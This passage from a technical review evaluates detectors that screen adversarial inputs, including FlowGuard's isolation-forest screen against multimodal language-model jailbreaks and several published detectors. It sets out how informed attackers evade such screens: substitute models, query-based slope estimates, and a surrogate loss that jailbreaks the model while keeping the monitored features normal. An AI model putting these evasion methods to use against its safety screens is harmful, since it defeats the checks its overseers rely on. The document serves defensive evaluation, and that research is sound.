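In Zaman and Shahzad's tests, the neural network's accuracy under attack was 72.0% without a defence, and the full system's was 84.5%. The gain is 12.5 percentage points, or 17.4% of the original accuracy, but they report it as 17.4 percentage points. An undefended SVM did better than either, at 86.5%.

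The rest of their table shows why. It gives precision, recall and F1 averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, and those averages exactly fit a test set of 200 inputs, with 173 in one class and 27 in the other. The number of correct answers in each class then follows from the published figures:

| System under attack | Accuracy | Correct in larger class, of 173 | Correct in smaller class, of 27 |
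|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 72.0% | 133 | 11 |
| Random forest, no defence | 79.5% | 153 | 6 |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% | 162 | 2 |
| Vote of the classifiers | 83.0% | 165 | 1 |
| Full SHIELD-IDS | 84.5% | 169 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, no defence | 86.0% | 172 | 0 |
| SVM, no defence | 86.5% | 173 | 0 |

The SVM gave every input the same label. The full system did almost the same and misclassified every input in the smaller class, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is robust. The table doesn't show which class is which. If the smaller class was malicious traffic, SHIELD-IDS missed all of it, and the isolation forest could have rejected at most four inputs, all of them normal. If the smaller class was normal traffic, SHIELD-IDS raised an alarm on all of it.

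On a second collection, from 2018, the system's accuracy under attack was 89.5%, compared with 94.0% for several undefended classifiers. Zaman and Shahzad attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the isolation forest rejecting legitimate traffic. They don't report the forest's own detection rate or AUROC, or the threshold they used.

They also claim that the forest "cannot be targeted by FGSM or any other gradient-based method", because it has no gradients. The claim about gradients is essentially true. If a tree splits at 0.40, moving an input value from 0.35 to 0.36 changes nothing, so the slope of the score is zero almost everywhere.

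An attacker doesn't need the forest's gradient to evade it. In Zaman and Shahzad's experiment, the FGSM perturbation came from the neural network, and a perturbed input would get past the forest if its path lengths stayed roughly the same. They also note that FGSM examples often fool models other than the one that supplied the gradient.

Their second attack shows another way round. ZOO estimates a slope from two queries, one on each side of the current value:

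$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{J(x+h)-J(x-h)}{2h}$$

Here $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise and $h$ is a small step. With $h = 0.1$, the queries for an input at 0.35 use the values 0.25 and 0.45, which fall on opposite sides of the split at 0.40, so the estimate can be nonzero. Zaman and Shahzad used this method on a random forest, whose output is also flat between splits. An attacker who could query an isolation forest's score could try the same method.

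### Messages that change one or two labels

In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) tested screens on the structured messages that some AI agents send to build user interfaces as they go. Each message lists the buttons, forms and data to display. A tampered message can be valid and still harmful, for example if a button labelled "View invoice" deletes the user's account.

These are malicious messages, not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attacker isn't trying to change a classifier's answer and no ε limits the size of the changes. But the experiment compares an autoencoder and an isolation forest on the same features, and some of the changes are small.

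Uddin and Hajira generated 3,000 harmless messages and made 1,000 malicious messages by altering harmless ones. They described each message with 18 numbers, including the number of components, the depth of nesting, counts of words such as "password", and the share of components with a harmless label but a risky action. The test set had 600 harmless and 200 malicious messages.

| Detector | AUROC | Malicious messages caught | False positives |
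|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.822 | 87 of 200 | 28 of 600 |
| Autoencoder | 0.863 | 147 of 200 | 39 of 600 |
| Supervised random forest | 0.952 | 148 of 200 | 3 of 600 |

The autoencoder's AUROC is only 0.04 higher than the isolation forest's, but the autoencoder caught 74% of malicious messages with a false positive rate of 6.5%, while the isolation forest caught 44% with a false positive rate of 4.7%. At the low false positive rates that matter in practice, the two differ much more than you would expect from their AUROCs.

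Part of the gap comes from the training data. The autoencoder trained on 2,400 harmless messages, while the isolation forest trained on those plus 800 malicious ones. Since isolation forests do badly with clusters of similar anomalies, one trained on harmless messages alone might have done better.

All three detectors did poorly on messages where the attacker changed only one or two labels. A typical message has about 20 components, so one mismatched button gives a mismatch score of only 0.05 and hardly affects the other features. Uddin and Hajira say that the isolation forest misses such messages because their features lie within the normal range. The supervised forest easily caught messages with dozens of extra components, and most of its 52 misses had one or two changed components.

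Averaging hides the one bad button, much as averaging reconstruction error over an image hides a few badly copied pixels. Uddin and Hajira suggest scoring individual components instead. Their 18 features could also include a flag for whether any button has a mismatched action, which would not shrink as the message grows. But an isolation forest trained only on harmless messages could not split on that flag if it had the same value in all of them.

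The autoencoder's code held eight numbers. With four, errors on harmless messages rose so much that the threshold became useless, and with 16, the autoencoder also reproduced malicious messages well. The same trade-off affects autoencoders on images. Choosing a code size by checking how well it separates malicious messages requires examples of them, so the design was not entirely unsupervised.

### Four numbers from a multimodal model

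The isolation forest did far better in a July 2026 conference paper on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowGuard, a screen against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks include conventional adversarial examples, such as a PGD-like attack on the image with ε = 4/255, and other attacks, such as writing the forbidden request as text inside the picture.

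FlowGuard runs the model three times, on the question alone, on the image alone with a neutral prompt, and on both together. Each run gives a set of probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Call these $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$. The screen reduces them to four numbers:

$$U_v = \mathrm{KL}(P_{mm}\|P_t), \qquad U_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_{mm}\|P_v)$$

$$R = 1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\|P_v), \qquad S = \tfrac12\big(H(P_t)+H(P_v)\big)-H(P_{mm})$$

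The first two measure how far the combined answer departs from the text-only and image-only answers, and $R$ measures how well those two answers agree. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for two equally likely tokens and 3 bits for eight. If the question alone leaves eight equally likely first tokens, the image alone leaves four, and the two together leave two, then $S = \tfrac12(3+2)-1 = 1.5$. A negative $S$ means combining the image and the question made the model less certain.

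An isolation forest with 100 trees trains on these four numbers from 10,000 ordinary image-question pairs. About 2,000 pairs would have been enough, since the AUROC hardly rose after that. At its default threshold of 0.5, the forest rejected 2.4% of harmless inputs. The whole check, including the three runs of the model, takes about 1.3 seconds per input.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, the screen cut the success rate of the PGD-like attack from 56.2% to 6.4% on one set of harmful requests. It cut the success rate of an attack that altered both image and text from 96.0% to 8.7%. The screen was weakest against attacks on the text alone. The success rate of one such attack, which fills the prompt with fake examples of bad behaviour, fell from 58.4% to 14.2%.

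Yeon and colleagues then compared the isolation forest with four other detectors. The first three rows show AUROCs for sets of harmless inputs: ordinary questions, questions that only sound harmful, and poor-quality photographs taken by blind people. The last three rows are for sets of harmful requests.

| Inputs | Isolation forest, four numbers | Autoencoder | One-class SVM | Supervised network, four numbers | Supervised network, raw outputs |
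|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.884 | 0.965 | 0.948 |
| MOSSBench | 0.938 | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.781 |
| VizWiz | 0.892 | 0.715 | 0.688 | 0.650 | 0.712 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.915 | 0.785 | 0.742 | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| VLSafe | 0.878 | 0.634 | 0.591 | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| VLSU | 0.885 | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.681 |

The supervised networks were trained on attacks from MM-SafetyBench and did best on that benchmark. On the other two sets of harmful requests, the network that used the four numbers was barely better than guessing. The supervised random forest in *AegisUI* didn't face this problem, because its training and test messages contained the same five kinds of attack.

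It is less clear why the isolation forest beat the autoencoder and the one-class SVM. Yeon and colleagues say those two performed poorly because multimodal features vary so much, but they don't say whether the two detectors received the four numbers or a larger input. If the input was the model's raw outputs, the table compares features more than detectors. If it was the four numbers, the autoencoder may have failed because it could reconstruct unusual values too. Bouman and Heskes showed that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct points far from its training data. An isolation forest's random splits, however, easily isolate a value well outside the normal range.

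The figures are also inconsistent. The isolation forest's AUROC on VLSafe is 0.878 in the table, but at least 0.905 for every attack in a breakdown of the same set. The two tables may use different harmless inputs for comparison.

The threshold results have a similar problem. When Yeon and colleagues set the forest to treat 5% of its training data as anomalous, it rejected 5.2% of harmless inputs and let 9.5% of attacks succeed. The default setting supposedly rejected only 2.4% of harmless inputs and let 8.2% of attacks succeed. With the same forest and inputs, a threshold that rejects fewer harmless inputs cannot also stop more attacks, so the two results must come from different forests or tests.

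The evidence for the four numbers themselves is stronger. When Yeon and colleagues ran the same kind of anomaly detector on the model's final hidden layer instead, the attack that altered both image and text succeeded 52.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the four numbers. Accuracy on harmless questions fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 2.4. With the 100 largest raw output values, 31.5% of attacks succeeded overall, compared with 8.3% for the four numbers.

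Of the four, $S$ matters most. Used alone, it had an AUROC above 0.88 on the harmful sets, while $R$ scored about 0.32 on VLSU, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The image and the question agreed more in those attacks than in normal inputs, so a detector based only on disagreement would have ranked the attacks as safer than normal inputs.

### Reaching the forest through a stand-in

FlowGuard also provides a direct test of Zaman and Shahzad's claim about gradients. Yeon and colleagues gave an attacker the gradients of the language model, though not of the isolation forest, which has no useful ones. The attacker minimised

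$$L_{\text{jailbreak}}(x') + \lambda\,\|\phi(x')-\mu\|_2$$

where $\phi(x')$ is the list of four numbers for the altered input and $\mu$ is its average on harmless inputs. The second term is a smooth stand-in for the forest's score, since inputs near the average tend to have long paths. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on looking normal.

| $\lambda$ | Attack success | Forest's average score | Forest's AUROC |
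|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

So a gradient attack can target an isolation forest. At $\lambda = 10$, the forest could hardly tell attacked inputs from harmless ones, but only 6.8% of those attacks still produced a harmful answer. The difficulty of producing a harmful answer while keeping all four numbers normal-looking protected the system, rather than the forest's lack of gradients. A forest that uses features without this conflict would not have the same protection.

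### Embeddings and plausible records

In *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran an isolation forest on the embeddings of a transformer classifier, DeBERTa-V3-Large. Each embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the whole input. The classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from 14 facts about them, written out as text. They had trained it with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the people in the data.

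The tests used five attacks. PGD used the model's gradients, while HopSkipJump used only its answers. The other three replaced some facts in the record with other values, such as a different country of birth. Two of those kept only replacements that were plausible given the rest of the record, with a cut-off that at least 99% of genuine records would pass. They needed only the model's answers and confidence for up to 500 trial records. The more effective of the two also used information about which facts the private training had made the model rely on more.

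The second screen in the table measures how the model divides its attention between facts that should matter for income, such as education, and those that should not, such as race. An unusual division suggests an attack. The figures are AUROCs.

| Screen | PGD | HopSkipJump | Random swaps | Plausible swaps | Plausible, targeted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
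| Attention check | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Both combined | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Supervised, trained on PGD | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Sardar and colleagues acknowledge that the isolation forest can miss changes that keep a record's embedding close to those of normal records. This is hard to fix with a better forest, because a plausible record with one fact changed may be an ordinary record of some other person, with little for a detector of unusual inputs to find. The case fits NIST's warning that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as normal data.

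Combining the two screens worked because they fail on different attacks. PGD moved the embedding far from normal but left the division of attention almost unchanged, while the targeted swaps mainly changed the division of attention and moved the embedding little.

### Why the ranking changes

An isolation forest is more likely to use an informative feature when there are few features to choose from. If every split picks one of $m$ features at random, the chance that a path of eight splits uses a particular feature is

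$$1-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^8$$

The chance that a path of eight splits uses a given number is 90% for FlowGuard's four numbers, 37% for the 18 in *AegisUI* and 0.8% for an embedding of 1,024. In a forest of 100 trees, fewer than one tree on average would use a given number from the embedding. Unusual inputs have paths shorter than eight splits, which lowers these chances further.

Yet the forest had an AUROC of 0.95 against PGD on 1,024 features and only 0.822 on 18, probably because PGD shifted many of the 1,024 at once. If one feature in ten moves well outside its normal range, a path of eight splits has a 57% chance of using at least one of them. The share of features that reveal the attack therefore matters more than their total number.

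The change must also be large compared with the normal variation in those features, and in the pixels of an attacked photograph it isn't. Normal variation may also explain why an isolation forest on a hidden layer worked well for Sardar and colleagues but poorly for Yeon and colleagues. Census records all follow one template, while photographs with questions can be about anything, so the hidden-layer values for the photographs and questions probably vary much more.

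The choice between a forest and an autoencoder may depend on the kind of anomaly. Suppose that a harmless interface message with 10 components usually has about 5 links to data, and one with 40 components usually has about 19. A message with 10 components and 19 links has a normal value on each feature but an abnormal combination. An autoencoder can learn how the two features are related and therefore reconstruct this message poorly. An isolation forest cuts on one feature at a time, so it needs several cuts to isolate the message. If an attack instead pushes a single number far beyond its usual range, as the attacks on multimodal models seem to do with $S$, one cut may be enough.

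This would explain why the autoencoder did better on interface messages and the isolation forest did better on multimodal inputs, but neither experiment tests this explanation. A test would require training both detectors on the same harmless data and features, setting both thresholds to the same false positive rate, and comparing attacks that break relations between features with attacks that push single features to extremes.

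## Attackers who know about the screen

Most of the detection rates so far are for attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker who knows about the screen tries to fool it too. Usually, many changes to an input of the same size can fool a classifier, and the attacker needs only one that also passes the screen.

A simple model shows that having to evade the screen as well can hinder an attacker only slightly. Suppose that, close to some image, the classifier's loss and the screen's score both rise in proportion to how far the image moves. Each rises fastest in one direction, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. An uninformed attacker moves in the classifier's direction, which also raises the screen's score at half its maximum rate. An informed attacker can instead move at right angles to the screen's direction, which leaves the score unchanged. The best such move still raises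 the loss by sin 60°, or 87% of the maximum, and a change that is 15% longer makes up the difference. The screen hinders this attacker greatly only if the two directions nearly coincide. If they are 10 degrees apart, the attacker keeps just 17% of the effect.

Real networks aren't linear, so how much a screen adds has to come from experiments in which someone attacks both models.

### The 2017 re-tests

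Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker, using versions of the CW attack. The first attacker knew only the classifier, the second also had the trained detector, and the third knew how the defender had built the detector but had to train a copy on separate data.

They measured the average Euclidean length of the change needed to produce a chosen wrong answer, rather than fixing ε. An effective detector should increase this length a lot. The table covers the detectors for which they give this length.

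| Detector | Dataset | Uninformed attacks caught | Length, no detector | Length, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Density of the last hidden layer | MNIST | most | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
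| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detectors in the first two rows caught nearly every attack by someone who didn't know about them, but an informed attacker evaded both every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger.

Random dropout was the most effective detector. It runs the classifier 30 times with different neurons switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which alone would have made it look fairly robust. They then adapted the attack to the detector, and 98% of the images got through. On CIFAR-10, evading the detector required changes about five times larger than fooling the classifier alone, but people still could not see them.

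One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested was closely related to the autoencoder screen, though none was an isolation forest or a GAN discriminator. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which training images vary most, as an optimal linear autoencoder does. It flagged images with unusually large values in the least important directions, which a linear autoencoder leaves out of its reconstruction. On MNIST this worked against attackers who didn't know about the detector, but only because the border of a digit image is nearly always black and attacks brighten it slightly. On CIFAR-10, attacked images were no different from normal ones by this measure. When Carlini and Wagner confined their changes to the important directions, the detector missed the attacks on MNIST too. Such changes would not raise the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder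 that kept those directions.

MagNet was not among the ten. Meng and Chen had tested it mainly against attackers who did not know about it. For attackers who did, they proposed that the defender train several autoencoders and pick one at random, so that an attacker could not know which was in use.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, gave their attacker the classifier and MagNet's general design, but none of its trained autoencoders. The attacker trained substitutes and searched for image changes that would get past them. The same changes defeated the real MagNet on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 length of the changes rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. A length of 0.45 is equivalent to changing every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two steps out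 of 255, and is about a quarter of the maximum length allowed at ε = 8/255. Carlini and Wagner reconstructed the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet themselves because Meng and Chen's published code did not include one.

The same paper covers APE-GAN, which cleans incoming images with a GAN's generator instead of an autoencoder. The attack succeeded every time, and cleaning moved the attacked images even further from the originals.

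### Four later detectors

By 2021, people proposing detectors more often tested them against attackers who knew about the detector. They usually had the attacker maximise a weighted sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and looking normal, and reported that the attack mostly failed. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) attributed these failures to the design of the attacks. An attack that maximises a weighted sum can use up the allowed change on making an image look extremely normal while the classifier still labels it correctly, or on fooling the classifier while the detector still flags the image. The paper's own attack uses the change only against whichever model it has not yet fooled.

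They tried it on four published detectors that nobody had broken:

- The honeypot detector plants deliberate weak spots in the classifier and watches for attacks that use them.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activations.
- The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed image.
- The pixel-statistics detector looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

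The attacker had full access to both models and had to produce a randomly chosen wrong answer, which is harder than producing just any wrong answer. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen answer and passed the detector, for the better of two versions of the attack.

| Detector | Original test | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
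|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Pixel statistics | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

In the last column, each detector rejects half of all normal images, which is too many for almost any working system. Rejecting images at random would let half of the attacks through. All four detectors let through more than half, so most attacked images scored as more normal than the median untouched image.

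Weak attacks had given no hint of this. Against FGSM, the honeypot detector had an AUROC of 0.994.

Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial examples to the inventors of the honeypot detector and dense layer analysis, who confirmed that the examples worked. The pixel-statistics result is less certain, because the team rebuilt that detector and used a small neural network for its final decision. The results apply to autoencoders, isolation forests and GAN discriminators only by analogy, since none of the four detectors is of those types. But three of the four were trained on labelled attacks, an advantage that an unsupervised screen doesn't have.

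One response is to train the detector against informed attackers, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does. The method alternates between finding input changes that get past both the classifier and the detector and training the detector to catch them. This is adversarial training applied to the detector instead of the classifier. A screen trained this way is no longer unsupervised, and it requires generating attacks throughout training.

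### Manipulating the reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is only a distance between two images, so it might seem harder to manipulate than a trained detector's output. In August 2026, Demchenko and colleagues tested this on detectors of AI-generated images. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which copies the generator's own images more accurately than real photographs. The detectors need no training because they simply run an image through the autoencoder and flag it as generated if the error is low.

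Demchenko and colleagues altered 300 generated images to raise their error and compared them with 100 untouched photographs. All three detectors became unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.5 or less, once the changes reached 3/255 or 4/255. The attack also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one the attacker targeted, and JPEG compression or blurring generally did not undo it. The more damaging version of the attack was also more noticeable, according to a measure of perceived difference.

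Some of this applies to screens against adversarial examples. An autoencoder has gradients, so an attacker can use them to change its error directly, and a substitute autoencoder may be good enough, as it was with MagNet. But Demchenko and colleagues wanted to raise the error and had no classifier to fool, whereas someone attacking a screened classifier has to fool it while keeping the error low. We therefore can't tell from the AUROCs how often an adversarial example would pass such a screen. They do suggest another kind of harm, since anyone who could raise the error of harmless images could overwhelm a screen's operators with false alarms.

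An informed attacker can also lower the error, at least if the autoencoder is linear. The squared error of an attacked image is then $\|r+\delta_{\text{out}}\|^2$, where $r$ and $\delta_{\text{out}}$ are the parts of the image and the perturbation that the autoencoder fails to copy. The attacker can remove the error completely by choosing $\delta_{\text{out}} = -r$. Liu and colleagues' autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.00051 on CIFAR-10, which gives $r$ a length of 1.25. An attack at ε = 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74. This is only a rough indication that an attacker could hide a perturbation and still have some of the allowed change left, because their autoencoder isn't linear and some pixels will be off by more than ε.

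### From a robust screen to a robust classifier

Experiments break one detector at a time, so they can't rule out that the next one will be better. Tramèr (2021) offers a general argument for scepticism in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

The argument treats the classifier and screen as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at ε on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of $x$. Suppose an attacker changes $x$ by at most ε/2 to produce $x'$.

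1. If the system accepts $x'$, the label is correct, because $x'$ is within ε of $x$.
2. If the system rejects $x'$, search the images within ε/2 of $x'$ for one that it accepts. There must be at least one, because $x$ itself is that close and the system accepts $x$.
3. Any image that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from $x$.
4. The system never gives a wrong label within ε of $x$, so the label of the image it found is correct.

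Adding the search to the system therefore gives a classifier that never has to reject an input and is robust at ε/2 wherever the original system was robust at ε. Similarly, error-correcting codes can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct.

The classifier's search is too large for anyone to run. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. The classifier would still exist mathematically, and it would need no more training data than the screen did.

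Tramèr's example is a detection system with a reported robust accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If that figure is correct, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data managed about 79%. Most researchers would have been very suspicious of a report that a new classifier had reached 90%, and the claim about detection deserved the same suspicion.

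Scores on *RobustBench*, which ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, have risen since then. The best of its CIFAR-10 models listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gets 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on unmodified images. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those two figures, so 90% no longer looks so implausible. The benchmark is more useful for checking claims at 16/255, because a classifier that is robust at 16/255 must also be robust at 8/255.

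ImageNet allows a direct check at 8/255, because the benchmark uses 4/255 for that dataset. Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models average 46.69%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the benchmark's ImageNet models on 1,000 images, and the eleven that did worst under PGD scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. A screened system with 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier 23 points above Bunzel's average.

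Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy in this sense, but Tramèr gives a lower limit for it, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Liu and colleagues report that their two-number screen caught every PGD image on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with about 10% false positives and a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time. That gives 100 − 10 − 0 − 5 = 85%. If the screen did as well against every attacker, it would imply a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost ten points above the best in Bunzel's list. It is much more likely that an informed attacker could beat the screen. Liu and colleagues' measurements may still be accurate, because they tested only uninformed attackers.

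Tramèr did this calculation for 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best then known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed at least 75% accuracy for their 2019 detector on CIFAR-10 with changes of length 2.9, while the best classifier got 30% at half that length. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

The main objection is that slow robust classifiers might be much easier to build than fast ones, in which case a good detector would imply nothing surprising. Tramèr has no proof against this. But adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and falls short only on new ones. This suggests a lack of data more than of computing power, and the search adds no data. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, also fit the argument closely.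 The best certified classifier Tramèr considers guaranteed 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and the certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

The argument does not cover adversarial patches, whose usual measure of size isn't a proper distance. It also does not apply to a screen that only needs to stop attackers who don't know about it.

### What still slows an informed attacker

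A screen can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. The class-conditional GAN screen forced an informed attacker to use larger changes and more optimisation steps. In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) found a similar benefit for DNR, one of the two detectors that other researchers later combined with U-CAN. At a threshold that rejected 10% of normal images, DNR was more accurate against an informed attacker than the unprotected classifier was. Its rejection rate rose with the size of the change and then fell, because larger changes let the attacker make the hidden layers look like those of a normal image from the wrong class. By contrast, when the attacker was uninformed, larger changes were easier to detect with MagNet's reconstruction error.

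Keeping the screen's details secret does not reliably stop attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues call someone who knows only the type of detector a limited-knowledge attacker, and such an attacker beat MagNet. In the re-test of ten detectors, attacks on a copy of the hidden-layer network also worked on the original 84% of the time on MNIST, and 98% of the time when the changes were 28% larger.

Query limits can do more, at least against attackers who have no good substitute model. Estimating slopes with two queries per value takes 6,144 queries to cover a CIFAR-10 image once, and an attack needs many such estimates. A cap of 1,000 queries per user would stop this method if the attacker can't open new accounts. Hiding the scores would also block it, but some other attacks need only the final answers.

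An isolation forest has no useful gradient, which slows some attacks. Despite the claim in the SHIELD-IDS paper, this doesn't stop attacks that transfer from a substitute model or rely on queries. The pixel-statistics detector originally had no useful gradient either, and Bryniarski and colleagues attacked it through a smooth approximation.

### What a fair test must include

The most important requirement for testing a screen is an attacker who knows about it, has access to both models and uses an attack designed for that screen. FGSM is fine as a first check, but Carlini and Wagner found that most detectors that catch it fail against stronger attacks. A standard attack is not enough. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack for its rankings but still invites attacks adapted to each defence, and Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from applying their method blindly. The test should also include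 attackers with less access, who use a substitute model or query the system, especially if the screen has no gradient.

When an attack fails, the tester must determine whether the screen was strong or the attack was weak. Sotgiu and colleagues recommend increasing the size of the change until the defence breaks. An attack with no limit on size should always succeed, so if accuracy never reaches zero, the attack is probably weak. Tramèr used this reasoning to identify a flawed evaluation in which a detector reportedly missed at most 5% of informed attacks on MNIST, even though the allowed change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

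*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, checks for other warning signs, such as a large gap between the results of attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't. It also limits the changes by their largest value, their Euclidean length or their absolute sum. Screens need testing under these different limits too, since MagNet did worse against concentrated changes than against spread-out ones.

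The results should give the detection rate and the false positive rate at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner suggest a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a test with 100 normal images would produce about one false alarm, while 10,000 would produce about 100, enough to measure the rate to within roughly a fifth. The normal images should include those that the classifier gets wrong. An AUROC alone isn't enough, because it doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.9931 against an attack that its detector had not trained on, but that attack was fixed.

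Tramèr also asks for the robust accuracy of the whole system, so that readers can compare it with the best classifiers at half the perturbation size. The tests should use harder images than MNIST digits, since the density detector that worked on MNIST was ineffective on CIFAR-10. The code should also be public. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after asking, and had to rebuild those detectors.
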